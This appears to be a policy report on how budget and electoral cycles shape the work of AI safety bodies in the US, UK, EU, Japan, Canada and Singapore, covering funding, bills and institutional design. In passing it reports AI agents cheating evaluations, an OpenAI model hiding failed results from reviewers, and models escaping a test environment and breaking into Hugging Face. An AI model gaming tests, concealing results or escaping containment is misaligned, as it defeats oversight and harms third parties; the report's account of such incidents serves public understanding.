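CAISI later built a more sophisticated system for testing the security of agents. Ordinary security tests try a fixed set of attacks, so they can make a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts. CAISI's system evolves better attacks by varying them, keeping the most successful ones and repeating the process. Staff then measure how much searching it takes to break each model. CAISI used the system to compare American and Chinese models and found the Chinese ones much more vulnerable.

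Some longer-term research continued under the heading of measurement. CAISI published work on how AI agents cheat in standard evaluations to get higher scores, which bears on whether people can trust today's test results and, later, tests of much more capable systems. It also requested public comments on agent security, including how threats might change over time and how developers could anticipate them, and received about 400 replies.

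The search for hidden behaviour in Chinese models could also contribute to long-horizon work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls testing models for backdoors an open research problem. A method that reliably found a hidden instruction in a Chinese model might also help find concealed aims in an American one. CAISI may therefore do some long-horizon work because rivalry with China makes it politically attractive.

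Interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and control fared worse within CAISI. The government had not abandoned them, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave DARPA the lead on both. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. As in Britain, political leaders had pushed aside some near-term social harms, and CAISI moved towards security rather than simply towards whatever was easiest to count.

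### The budget year by year

Congress first allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal year 2024. CAISI's funding has always been a small part of NIST's AI budget, and NIST lists it separately in its accounts only in some years.

| Financial year | CAISI or its predecessor | All AI work at NIST | NIST laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | – | $857.2 million |
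| 2025 | No separate figure; about $5 million from a loan | $51.0 million | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | $56.0 million | $843.9 million |
| 2027 (request) | $27 million to $28 million | $73.0 million | $729.2 million |

The laboratory figures leave out one-off projects that members of Congress secured, mostly for outside organisations. The figures come from the March and June versions of *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026).

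The loan provided $10 million over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP adds half of it to the 2026 appropriation to reach a working budget of about $15 million. But Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instruction that NIST spend at least $55 million on AI, with "up to" $10 million of that going through CAISI, so CAISI could receive less.

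In 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI, so lack of money was not the only constraint. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, by using money left over from earlier years. Vacant posts and a year on temporary funding probably both contributed to the delay in committing the money.

The 2027 request would add $16 million to CAISI's base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. NIST's June presentation put the total at $28 million, apparently because it included an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists that adjustment separately. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of leading models, and is also meant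 to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values".

NIST attached one performance measure to the increase, the number of rapid testing reports that CAISI publishes on leading models. With the extra money, CAISI would publish 8 in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, compared with 4 and 5 without it. CAISI could meet this target without doing any research on agents that cheat. The hiring plan is broader than the target, since 9 of the 34 new posts are for research scientists or research engineers, though the job titles do not specify what they would study.

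The administration would spend more on CAISI and cut the rest of NIST's laboratory budget to cover the increase and make further savings. Laboratory funding as a whole would fall by about 14 per cent. Among the slower kinds of science, quantum science would lose 32 per cent against its inflation-adjusted base and biotechnology 35 per cent, while a programme for exploratory measurement research would shrink from $25.8 million to $20 million. NIST's total budget would fall even more steeply, but two-thirds of that drop comes from leaving out the one-off projects.

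In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to give NIST and CAISI more money (ARI, 2026). The House committee's bill gave NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president had requested. That is $119 million below the 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The bill did restore a manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end, and it included $275 million for members' research projects.

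COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reported in May that Senate subcommittees were still drafting their bills. Agencies were on temporary funding until 11 December, so CAISI could not count on the money for its 34 new posts.

### Proposals to put CAISI into law

Congress has tried several times to establish CAISI in law. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* describes a 2024 bill, never enacted, that would have created a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, revived a bill that would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* places the centre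 under a title on standards, evaluation tools and international cooperation.

The most ambitious proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan produced in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and give its director 27 duties. CAISI would license outside auditors to inspect leading developers, review the auditors' findings, and receive reports of serious incidents within 15 days of discovery.

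The draft gives more weight to long-term risk than the March 2026 focus areas do. It lists interpretability among CAISI's purposes, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. CAISI would have to tell Congress each year which dangerous capabilities AI systems might plausibly gain "in the upcoming years". But the section that establishes CAISI would expire three years after becoming law, so a six-year project would outlast its legal basis unless Congress renewed the section.

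The $100 million might also cover less new work than it seems. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year for its existing tasks under the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement. That would leave $16 million for the new system of audits and incident reports and any extra research. IFP favours a larger CAISI and based its estimate on assumptions about staffing and pay, so the true cost could be well below $84 million.

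IFP's cheaper option suggests that collaboration with DARPA, the agency that leads the government's interpretability and control research, would be cut first when money is short. A "limited" CAISI with $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and draft standards, but IFP thought it would lack the capacity for this collaboration. The president's request for 2027 is almost exactly this amount.

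Obernolte also introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a centre for the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. This description omits safety, which the 2024 bill's stated purpose mentioned. The House Science Committee's substitute text calls the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0.

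This version would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration had asked for. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

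In July Obernolte turned another part of the discussion draft into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers audits, transparency and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin among the bill's sponsors, so both proposals have bipartisan support.

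Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if one passed, CAISI would need an appropriation each year.

### The June 2026 order on access to models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order followed a jump in AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly assembled a taskforce after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but the agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks later. This new evidence about risk gave the administration a good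 reason to want faster testing at a time when no presidential election was near.

CAISI already had early access to some models through its agreements. The order made this access a general policy with a deadline. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department also used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them on 1 July. After that, other companies had a strong reason to volunteer their models, which probably increased the number the government had to test.

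CAISI's share of this testing is not public, but it is probably large because CAISI is industry's main contact for testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but did not release it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and argues that people need verifiable evidence about AI systems, not just faith in institutions. Such evidence is harder to get while the framework remains unpublished.

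The order could crowd out research, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that five developers each submit a major model every three months, and that testing each model occupies ten people for 30 days. With 20 models a year, CAISI would be testing an average of 1.6 at any time (20 × 30 ÷ 365), which would occupy about 16 people. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a budget of $15 million would pay for at most 43. Testing would occupy more than a third of them, compared with about a fifth of the 77 that $27 million could support.

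Averages also understate the workload in the busiest weeks. If four developers submitted models in the same month, testing would need 40 of the 43 people, and nearly all research would stop until the tests were finished. A researcher who loses one month in four to urgent tests may lose more than a quarter of the year's progress, because complex work takes time to resume. The administration wrote its 2027 request before the order, so the $27 million did not include money for the extra work.

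Testing and research do not always compete. IFP expects CAISI to spend heavily on building tests at first and then reuse them for years, freeing engineers for other work. That seems optimistic because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in months, so models may soon pass every task in a test. A better argument is that testers sometimes discover research problems. CAISI's staff would have had little reason to study cheating if agents had not cheated in their evaluations.

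By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Urgent testing may have displaced the research, but CAISI may instead have continued it in secret, lacked a director with the authority to approve publication, or avoided findings that the White House might dislike. In its budget submission, NIST also announces a government-wide policy against using federal money to publish research unless a statute requires it or an agency approves it in advance.

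PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to White House* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, states that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could give CAISI more influence, as moving closer to the prime minister did for AISI. It could also fill the staff's time with questions that need same-day answers. AISI's director was able to put a warning in a letter that the prime minister then made public, but an informal reporting line leaves little public record.

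The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a more distant subject than the "demonstrable risks" of 2025. But the center was no longer publishing the research that could show whether its work had changed along with its name.

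## Whether the cycles explain the changes

In 2025 AISI and CAISI dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other. Both moved towards national security and gave up a social subject (bias at AISI, harm to individual rights at CAISI). A centre-left government made the change in Britain, and a right-wing government made it in the United States. Budget and electoral cycles are one possible cause of changes like these. The main alternative explanations are party ideology, pressure from AI companies, new evidence about risk, and shorter forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.

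### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When a change should come | Which way it should go | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Near a budget decision or election, without new evidence | Towards harms that staff can count within a year | Until the body gets longer or safer funding |
| Party ideology | Soon after a different party takes power | Towards the new party's causes, whether near or distant | Until that party loses power |
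| Company pressure | When companies lobby or renegotiate access | Towards tests that companies accept, away from binding rules | As long as the body needs their consent |
| New evidence | After a test result or incident, at any point in the cycle | Towards the risk that the evidence concerns | Through changes of government, while the evidence stands |
| Shorter forecasts | Gradually, and in several countries at once | Towards severe harms expected soon, away from slow research | Until forecasts lengthen again |

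Drift and shorter forecasts are the hardest to tell apart, because both favour work that finishes quickly. They affect work differently when it is quick but its results are hard to count, such as a two-year study of how to oversee an AI agent that can recognise when it is being tested. A research manager who expects powerful AI soon would expand that study, while one worried about the next annual report would be inclined to cut it.

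### The British and American records

Party ideology best explains the American changes of 2025. The Trump administration began them within hours of taking office and finished renaming the institute in under five months. It also removed subjects that Republicans had criticised for years, and has not restored them. There is less evidence of a budget motive, since Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute both before and after the changes.

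Ideology explains the British renaming less well. Labour had not campaigned against research on bias, and it waited seven months after winning office to rename the institute. The timing, four months before the spending review, is consistent with drift, but dropping bias, an easily counted harm, is not. The government may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, in which case the American election helped to redirect AISI.

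New evidence explains the later expansions better than it explains the renamings. The American order of June 2026 followed a jump in AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also came five months before congressional elections, so an electoral motive is possible. But the administration kept the finished testing framework secret, so voters couldn't see it and reward the administration for it.

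AISI's work on control grew after the renaming, even though much of that work is hard to count. This growth fits shorter forecasts better than it fits drift. CAISI offers some support for the drift hypothesis, because NIST proposed to judge the results of its extra funding by the number of rapid test reports, which is the sort of pressure the hypothesis describes. Work on control and interpretability also went mainly to another agency, but that was a political choice made openly.

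The Alignment Project also fits a milder version of the cycle argument. AISI launched it weeks after a multi-year settlement, when a long project needed the fewest renewals. A manager responding sensibly to the budget cycle would start slow work then, and less of it as March 2029 approached. AISI's decision not to plan a similar programme in 2026 is consistent with this, but one year is too short to show a pattern.

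Company pressure is difficult to test because successful pressure may leave no public trace. In a 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Onwurah also called it a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford to take a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. The letter identifies a possible channel of influence but gives no evidence that such influence changed a grant or a research topic.

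AISI told the prime minister that an OpenAI model had hidden failed results from reviewers, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Both events count against strong company control, but companies could still influence which subjects are studied. A developer has its own reasons to want tests of whether its models help people make biological weapons, but it might be slower to cooperate with a study of how its products affect children.

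### Four bodies with other arrangements

Comparing bodies with different funding and legal arrangements is another way to test whether the cycles explain the changes. If short cycles narrow a body's work, bodies with longer funding should do more long-term work.

| Body | Funding pattern | Basis | Main work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Annual budgets within a seven-year framework | AI Act | Enforcing duties on model developers |
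| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Five-year grant, with a later top-up | Government decision | Tracking risks, research and evaluations |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Supplementary budgets | Government decision | Guides, tests and evaluation tools |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Funding through a university centre | Government designation | Practical testing methods and research |

The European Union sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. A law sets the AI Office's subjects, so a new commissioner cannot simply drop one. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) gives the European Commission's list of systemic risks under the Act. The list includes loss of control, the danger in AISI's November letter. It also includes manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are close to the subjects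 that AISI and CAISI gave up.

The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill than AISI or CAISI does, but this cannot explain the breadth of that list, because European lawmakers chose the risks before the office had its enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

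The AI Office has started with compliance. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This work is necessary, but little of it is long-horizon research. A seven-year framework can make funding more predictable without making it generous. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation, which reported that the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people and that limited staff and money were hampering enforcement. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

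The law did not prevent political influence either. Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the start of enforcement, reports that the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff, to December 2027, and its rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act. The delay weakened protection against harms that are already occurring, whereas drift would have strengthened it.

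Canada comes closest to the steady case needed to test the drift hypothesis. Its institute began with C$50 million over five years. In July 2025 it contributed C$1 million, about 2 per cent of that sum, to the Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025). The institute has kept "safety" in its name through a change of prime minister and a general election. But the same party stayed in power, so an explanation based on the governing party's ideology would also predict continuity.

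In June 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised the institute a further C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and publish evaluations. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) describes this as a top-up to an existing programme. Safety was still a smaller priority than turning AI research into businesses, which the strategy gave C$130 million, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). The strategy presents safety largely as a way to make Canadians trust AI enough to use it.

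Japan's AI Safety Institute provides the clearest evidence that scarce money narrows a public body's work. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April 2026 draft plan by the Cabinet Office (内閣府) to strengthen the institute, lists 31 staff, including people shared with other organisations, and funding of ¥380 million (roughly $2.5 million) from a supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office admitted that the institute could not properly test advanced models itself and did not look for hidden backdoors. It blamed a shortage of people and money, and said the institute had produced only safety guides for companies as a result.

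The institute started with work such as guides, which are quick to write and easy to report. It had no long-term programme to abandon, so its focus was narrow from the start rather than narrowing over time. The amount of funding also seems to have mattered more than how often the government renewed it.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff at the institute, to match Britain. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion in that year's supplementary budget, about 23 times the earlier sum. But its roadmap plans for only 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028, and in April officials were still working out how to give the institute stable funding.

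The extra money has not removed the preference for countable results. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from Japan's industry ministry (経済産業省), sets targets for work under the same supplementary budget, including one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new systems, three datasets and one evaluation program, on a 15-month schedule. The ministry's ultimate aim is to raise private investment in AI. AISI Japan's own account, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), describes working groups on healthcare, robotics and data quality, which also suit companies that want to use AI soon.

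New evidence has also influenced Japan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government revised its national AI plan in June 2026, only six months after writing it, and that the draft stressed cyberattacks using models such as Claude Mythos.

Electoral cycles do not easily explain Singapore's approach. Its long-governing party has less reason than most to worry about the next election, yet the country's AI safety institute is known for practical testing methods rather than research on distant dangers. Singapore placed the institute in the Digital Trust Centre, which the government had founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. That sum also covers research on subjects such as privacy, so it does not show what Singapore spends on AI safety.

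Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that rely on usable guidance and the wider research community. That focus may simply suit a small country without a leading AI developer. The comparison covers only four bodies, all different in size and purpose, so it cannot isolate the effect of funding length, but it does show that a long political horizon is not enough to produce long-horizon AI work.

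### The international network

The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renew their budgets on different dates, so a change they make together is hard to explain by one country's cycle. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development.

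Politics probably contributed too. The United States, which had brought the network together, and the UK, which was about to coordinate it, had both already removed "safety" from their institutes' names. They could still agree on measurement with members such as Canada and Japan, which had kept the word. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

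The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of language models. According to the AI Security Institute, it advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. Singapore's institute wrote separately about testing whole applications instead of the models inside them. Canada's institute discussed how much evaluators should publish, since full details of a test for biological weapons knowledge could help people seeking such weapons.

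Evaluators can use this guidance now, and they will need sound measurements even more when systems become more dangerous. But the guidance will not help them make a system safe after it has failed a test. The network plans to work next on the abilities of AI agents, which is also a measurement problem.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Tests of Anthropic's models also led to security incidents that summer.

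Politicians reacted quickly but in different ways. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Three days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of the most advanced models, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

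Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed up. But Uuk also reported that Trump had dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax" and that the US government opposed international regulation. All these governments had heard about the same incidents, so their different responses suggest that ideology affects what leaders do with new evidence.

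In October, a Commons committee in Britain opened an inquiry with no end date, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence. The UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. An inquiry that can return to unanswered questions may keep some attention on the subject after news coverage fades.

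The incidents explain only part of the new money. Japan's increase, Canada's top-up and the American request to expand CAISI all came before July. AISI's extra £120 million followed the incidents, and Hürriyet Daily News linked the package to the pressure they had created. The yearly Budget let the chancellor provide the money within four months, in the middle of a longer settlement, so in this case a short budget cycle helped the government respond to evidence.

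The attack also gave officials a real case of loss of control, which had been a standard example of a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate. After July, investigators could give a date, name the victim and describe how the models had escaped. That strengthened the case for work on containing today's agents much more than the case for theoretical research on future systems. The partnership that Canada and Britain renewed in October gives priority to security standards, information sharing, and technical cooperation on capabilities and evaluation. It does not list alignment research as a priority, although Canada had helped fund such research a year earlier.

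Some of the spending is hard to explain by the incidents alone. The attack on Hugging Face revealed nothing new about biology, but the October package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats. Ministers may have had separate evidence about that danger. They may also have used public alarm about AI to fund a project they already wanted.

More money would not have closed every gap that the incidents exposed. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts tests that developers run before releasing a model, so it was unclear whether the EU could enforce anything against OpenAI. Fixing this would require a clearer law, and passing one takes longer than announcing a budget.

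### If powerful AI arrives within one spending review

The drift hypothesis is much weaker if dangerous AI capabilities are only two or three years away. Britain's settlement for day-to-day spending runs until March 2029. The Japanese institute's roadmap, which runs to the end of the 2028 financial year, includes the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. If it arrives on that timetable, even a minister who cares only about the current settlement period has good reason to fund work on catastrophic risks.

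The objection is convincing for work that can finish in time, such as testing whether agents can escape their environment, building monitors that catch them, and planning what to do when one gets out. A minister who wants results before an election and a researcher who fears a catastrophe in 2028 could both choose these projects. So an outsider could not infer from a public body's move towards them that budgets were distorting its judgement.

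Slow research is different, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Suppose officials see a 60 per cent chance that this happens before March 2029 and a 40 per cent chance that it happens after 2032. A quick project worth *S* helps only in the first case, and a six-year project worth *L* helps only in the second. The slow project has the higher expected value if:

0.4 × *L* > 0.6 × *S*, or equivalently *L*/*S* > 1.5

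A short forecast is a sound reason to favour quick work to some extent. On the forecast alone, the slow project has to be worth 1.5 times as much as the quick one. If it must also pass five renewals, each with an 85 per cent chance of success, that threshold rises by a further factor of 2.25, to about 3.4 times. Short forecasts therefore justify only part of the bias against slow work.

AI may itself speed up research. If AI systems could cut a six-year theoretical project to two years, the project would fit inside one budget settlement and need fewer renewals. AI could do less to shorten a study that has to follow people or institutions for six years.

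Training also takes time. A doctorate usually takes three to six years, so a student who starts now may not finish before 2030. An institute that expects a crisis in 2028 has good reason to hire experienced people and train nobody. If every institute does this, they will compete for the same few specialists and have no successors ready should the crisis come later. Japan plans to borrow officials from other ministries for one or two years, which fills posts quickly, but many of them will leave soon after learning the work.

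The objection applies least well to gradual social effects. Powerful AI could weaken people's skills as they hand over more of their work, make it harder for young people to start a career, or leave countries dependent on a few companies. These changes could take a decade even if the technology that causes them arrives in 2028, and there may be no single incident to alert a minister. Researchers also need measurements from before the change to know how much has been lost. If nobody tests how well junior doctors diagnose patients without AI while many still do so, researchers won't be able to collect those figures later, even with a larger budget.

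## Funding arrangements that protect long-horizon work

A study that follows people or institutions for six years needs money that outlasts at least one budget decision. Governments can reserve a share of a public body's yearly budget for such work, provide money that does not expire at the end of the year, or set the budget several years ahead. They can also set up a linked foundation that accepts private gifts, or give the body an endowment. These options are listed roughly from weakest to strongest protection, and the stronger ones usually need more people's consent and leave later governments with less control.

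### A reserved share of the yearly budget

The director of an AI risk body could reserve a fifth of its budget for long-horizon work without outside approval. The next director could drop the rule, so it would probably last longer if ministers wrote it into the body's published terms or the legislature made it law. From 1982, American law required federal agencies with large research budgets to spend a set share on small businesses, 3.2 per cent in recent years, but even that requirement lapsed in October 2025, when Congress missed the deadline to renew it.

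A reserved share stops a body from moving long-horizon money to other work, but it doesn't prevent cuts to the whole budget. If ministers halved the £60 million, the long-horizon work would lose half its money too. Managers could also relabel ordinary testing as long-horizon research, so an auditor would need a definition of long-horizon research to check projects against.

The arrangement weakens accountability only slightly because legislators still vote on the whole budget every year. Its main drawback is reduced flexibility. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a director might want every engineer to work on urgent tests for a month. The rule could allow this if the body had to make up the lost research time within, say, two years.

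### Money that does not expire

Congress can let an agency keep an appropriation until the agency has spent it. A team whose budget arrives late then doesn't need to rush its purchases before the fiscal year ends in September. NIST's AI programme already has some of this freedom, since it planned to use money in 2026 that was left over from earlier years.

Congress can also take back unspent money by passing a law called a rescission. Congress used to fund public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money began to close within weeks. Legislators who want savings can easily target a large unspent balance, and they may reasonably ask why an agency needs more money when it has not used what it has.

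British rules are less generous, even for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund ambitious research. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) from DSIT, the technology department at the time, any grant that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the financial year lapses. The department will replace that money the following year only to pay bills that ARIA already owed.

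ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records spending of £152.3 million against a limit of £183.9 million. ARIA expands, changes or stops programmes as results come in, rather than trying to spend up to its limit. That is a sensible way to run risky research, but ARIA has no right to carry the unspent money into the next year for a better project.

### Multi-year settlements

In Britain, the Treasury and the parent department can agree a body's budget for several years without a new law. DSIT (2025) published its research plans to March 2030, including these for ARIA and AISI:

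| Financial year | ARIA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £184 million | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £220 million | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £300 million | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £300 million | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £400 million | £60 million |

The plan gave AISI stability but no growth. Its £240 million was meant to maintain current operations, and inflation would reduce what each year's £60 million could buy. The £120 million announced in October 2026 was in addition to the £240 million. ARIA's budget, by contrast, would more than double.

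Ministers can undo a funding settlement without a vote on the change itself. DSIT called its figures a guide and planned to move money away from work that was not delivering the expected results. This flexibility helps a department respond to evidence, but it also lets a new minister take money from a long project.

Even so, a settlement can greatly improve a project's chances. In the earlier renewal model, funding the six-year project in two three-year blocks instead of annually would cut the number of renewals from five to one and raise the chance of finishing from about 0.44 to 0.85.

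That assumes that a three-year renewal is no riskier than a yearly one. If the risk instead accumulates at the same yearly rate, the renewal succeeds with probability 0.85^3, or about 0.61. The project is still more likely to finish than under annual funding, because nobody reviews its budget in the last two years. Three-year blocks would help unless the chance of renewal fell below 44 per cent.

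### ARIA's legal protection

ARIA has statutory protection as well as a multi-year settlement. The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* prevents ministers from using regulations to dissolve the agency until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Closing it sooner would require a new Act. After that date, ministers must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses to dissolve it by regulations.

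The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but is likely to fail. The chair appoints the chief executive and other executives, and a minister can block an appointment only on national security grounds. The framework agreement leaves the choice of programmes to ARIA and puts off its first formal review until 2032. For ARIA's first settlement, the Treasury had to approve only one business case, rather than one for each large programme.

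The Act does not protect ARIA's income. It provides that a minister "may make grants to ARIA", so a hostile government could stop funding the agency without abolishing it, much as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment. The minister also appoints the chair and can remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate.

The government first promised ARIA £800 million, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The agency spent slowly at first (£30.7 million in 2024–25), but by March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514.1 million. Even after subtracting the £145 million it had spent on research over the previous two years, about £369 million of that remains, far more than its planned budget for 2026–27. Yet to show in its accounts that it could keep operating,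 ARIA cited an approved grant for that year only.

These agreements may protect ARIA better than the Act does. If a minister stopped the grant, more than 200 research teams would be short of money they were counting on, and many of those teams are in universities and small companies that could complain to their MPs. The agreements would also make it harder for a new government to change course for good reasons.

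This freedom comes with some loss of openness. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, though it must publish who receives its programme funding unless national security prevents this. The public auditor examines its accounts, and Parliament can call its chief executive to give evidence.

No hostile government has yet tested ARIA's protection. Labour kept the agency after the 2024 election and increased its budget. When Burnham broke up the technology department in July 2026, ARIA passed to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

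### A linked foundation

A linked foundation is a separate non-profit that raises private money for a public agency's work. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create one for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. IFP expects the foundation to support industry partnerships and large fellowship programmes, which could help train the specialists that AI risk bodies lack. But CAISI would still depend on Congress to fund its core work, so the foundation could not replace the $27 million in the president's 2027 request.

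Congress has to pass a law to create the foundation, and donors then have to give it money. The bill failed in the last Congress, and its sponsors have reintroduced it. A British agency may not need a separate foundation, since ARIA's Act lets ARIA accept gifts directly.

Private money can fund a fellowship through a government shutdown or a bad budget year. But donors face recessions and changes of leadership too, and may give for only a year or two at a time. They also tend to choose the subject, so a foundation's staff may have less freedom than its income suggests. Legislators have less control over a foundation than over an agency, and may cut the agency's appropriation if they think donors will make up the difference.

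### An endowment

An endowment is capital that a body invests to fund its work from the returns. A body that spends 4 per cent of its endowment a year would need £300 million to fund £12 million of annual research, which is more than AISI's whole four-year settlement. Funding all of AISI this way would take £1.5 billion.

The Treasury would have to give up that sum at once, and Parliament would have to approve it. British governments generally avoid paying public bodies before those bodies need the money. ARIA, for example, must keep its cash balances to a minimum, so it cannot build up an endowment from its grant. A later parliament could still pass a law to reclaim the capital, as Finland's parliament could with the Sitra fund, but it would have to do so openly.

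Britain used National Lottery money in 1998 to set up the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, now called Nesta, which had an endowment of about £250 million. In 2010 the coalition government decided to move it out of the public sector, in a review that closed many other bodies. It became a charity in 2012 and kept its capital. The endowment protected the organisation but did not tie it to the subjects in its original name, and Nesta has since chosen to concentrate on early childhood, healthy lives and home heating.

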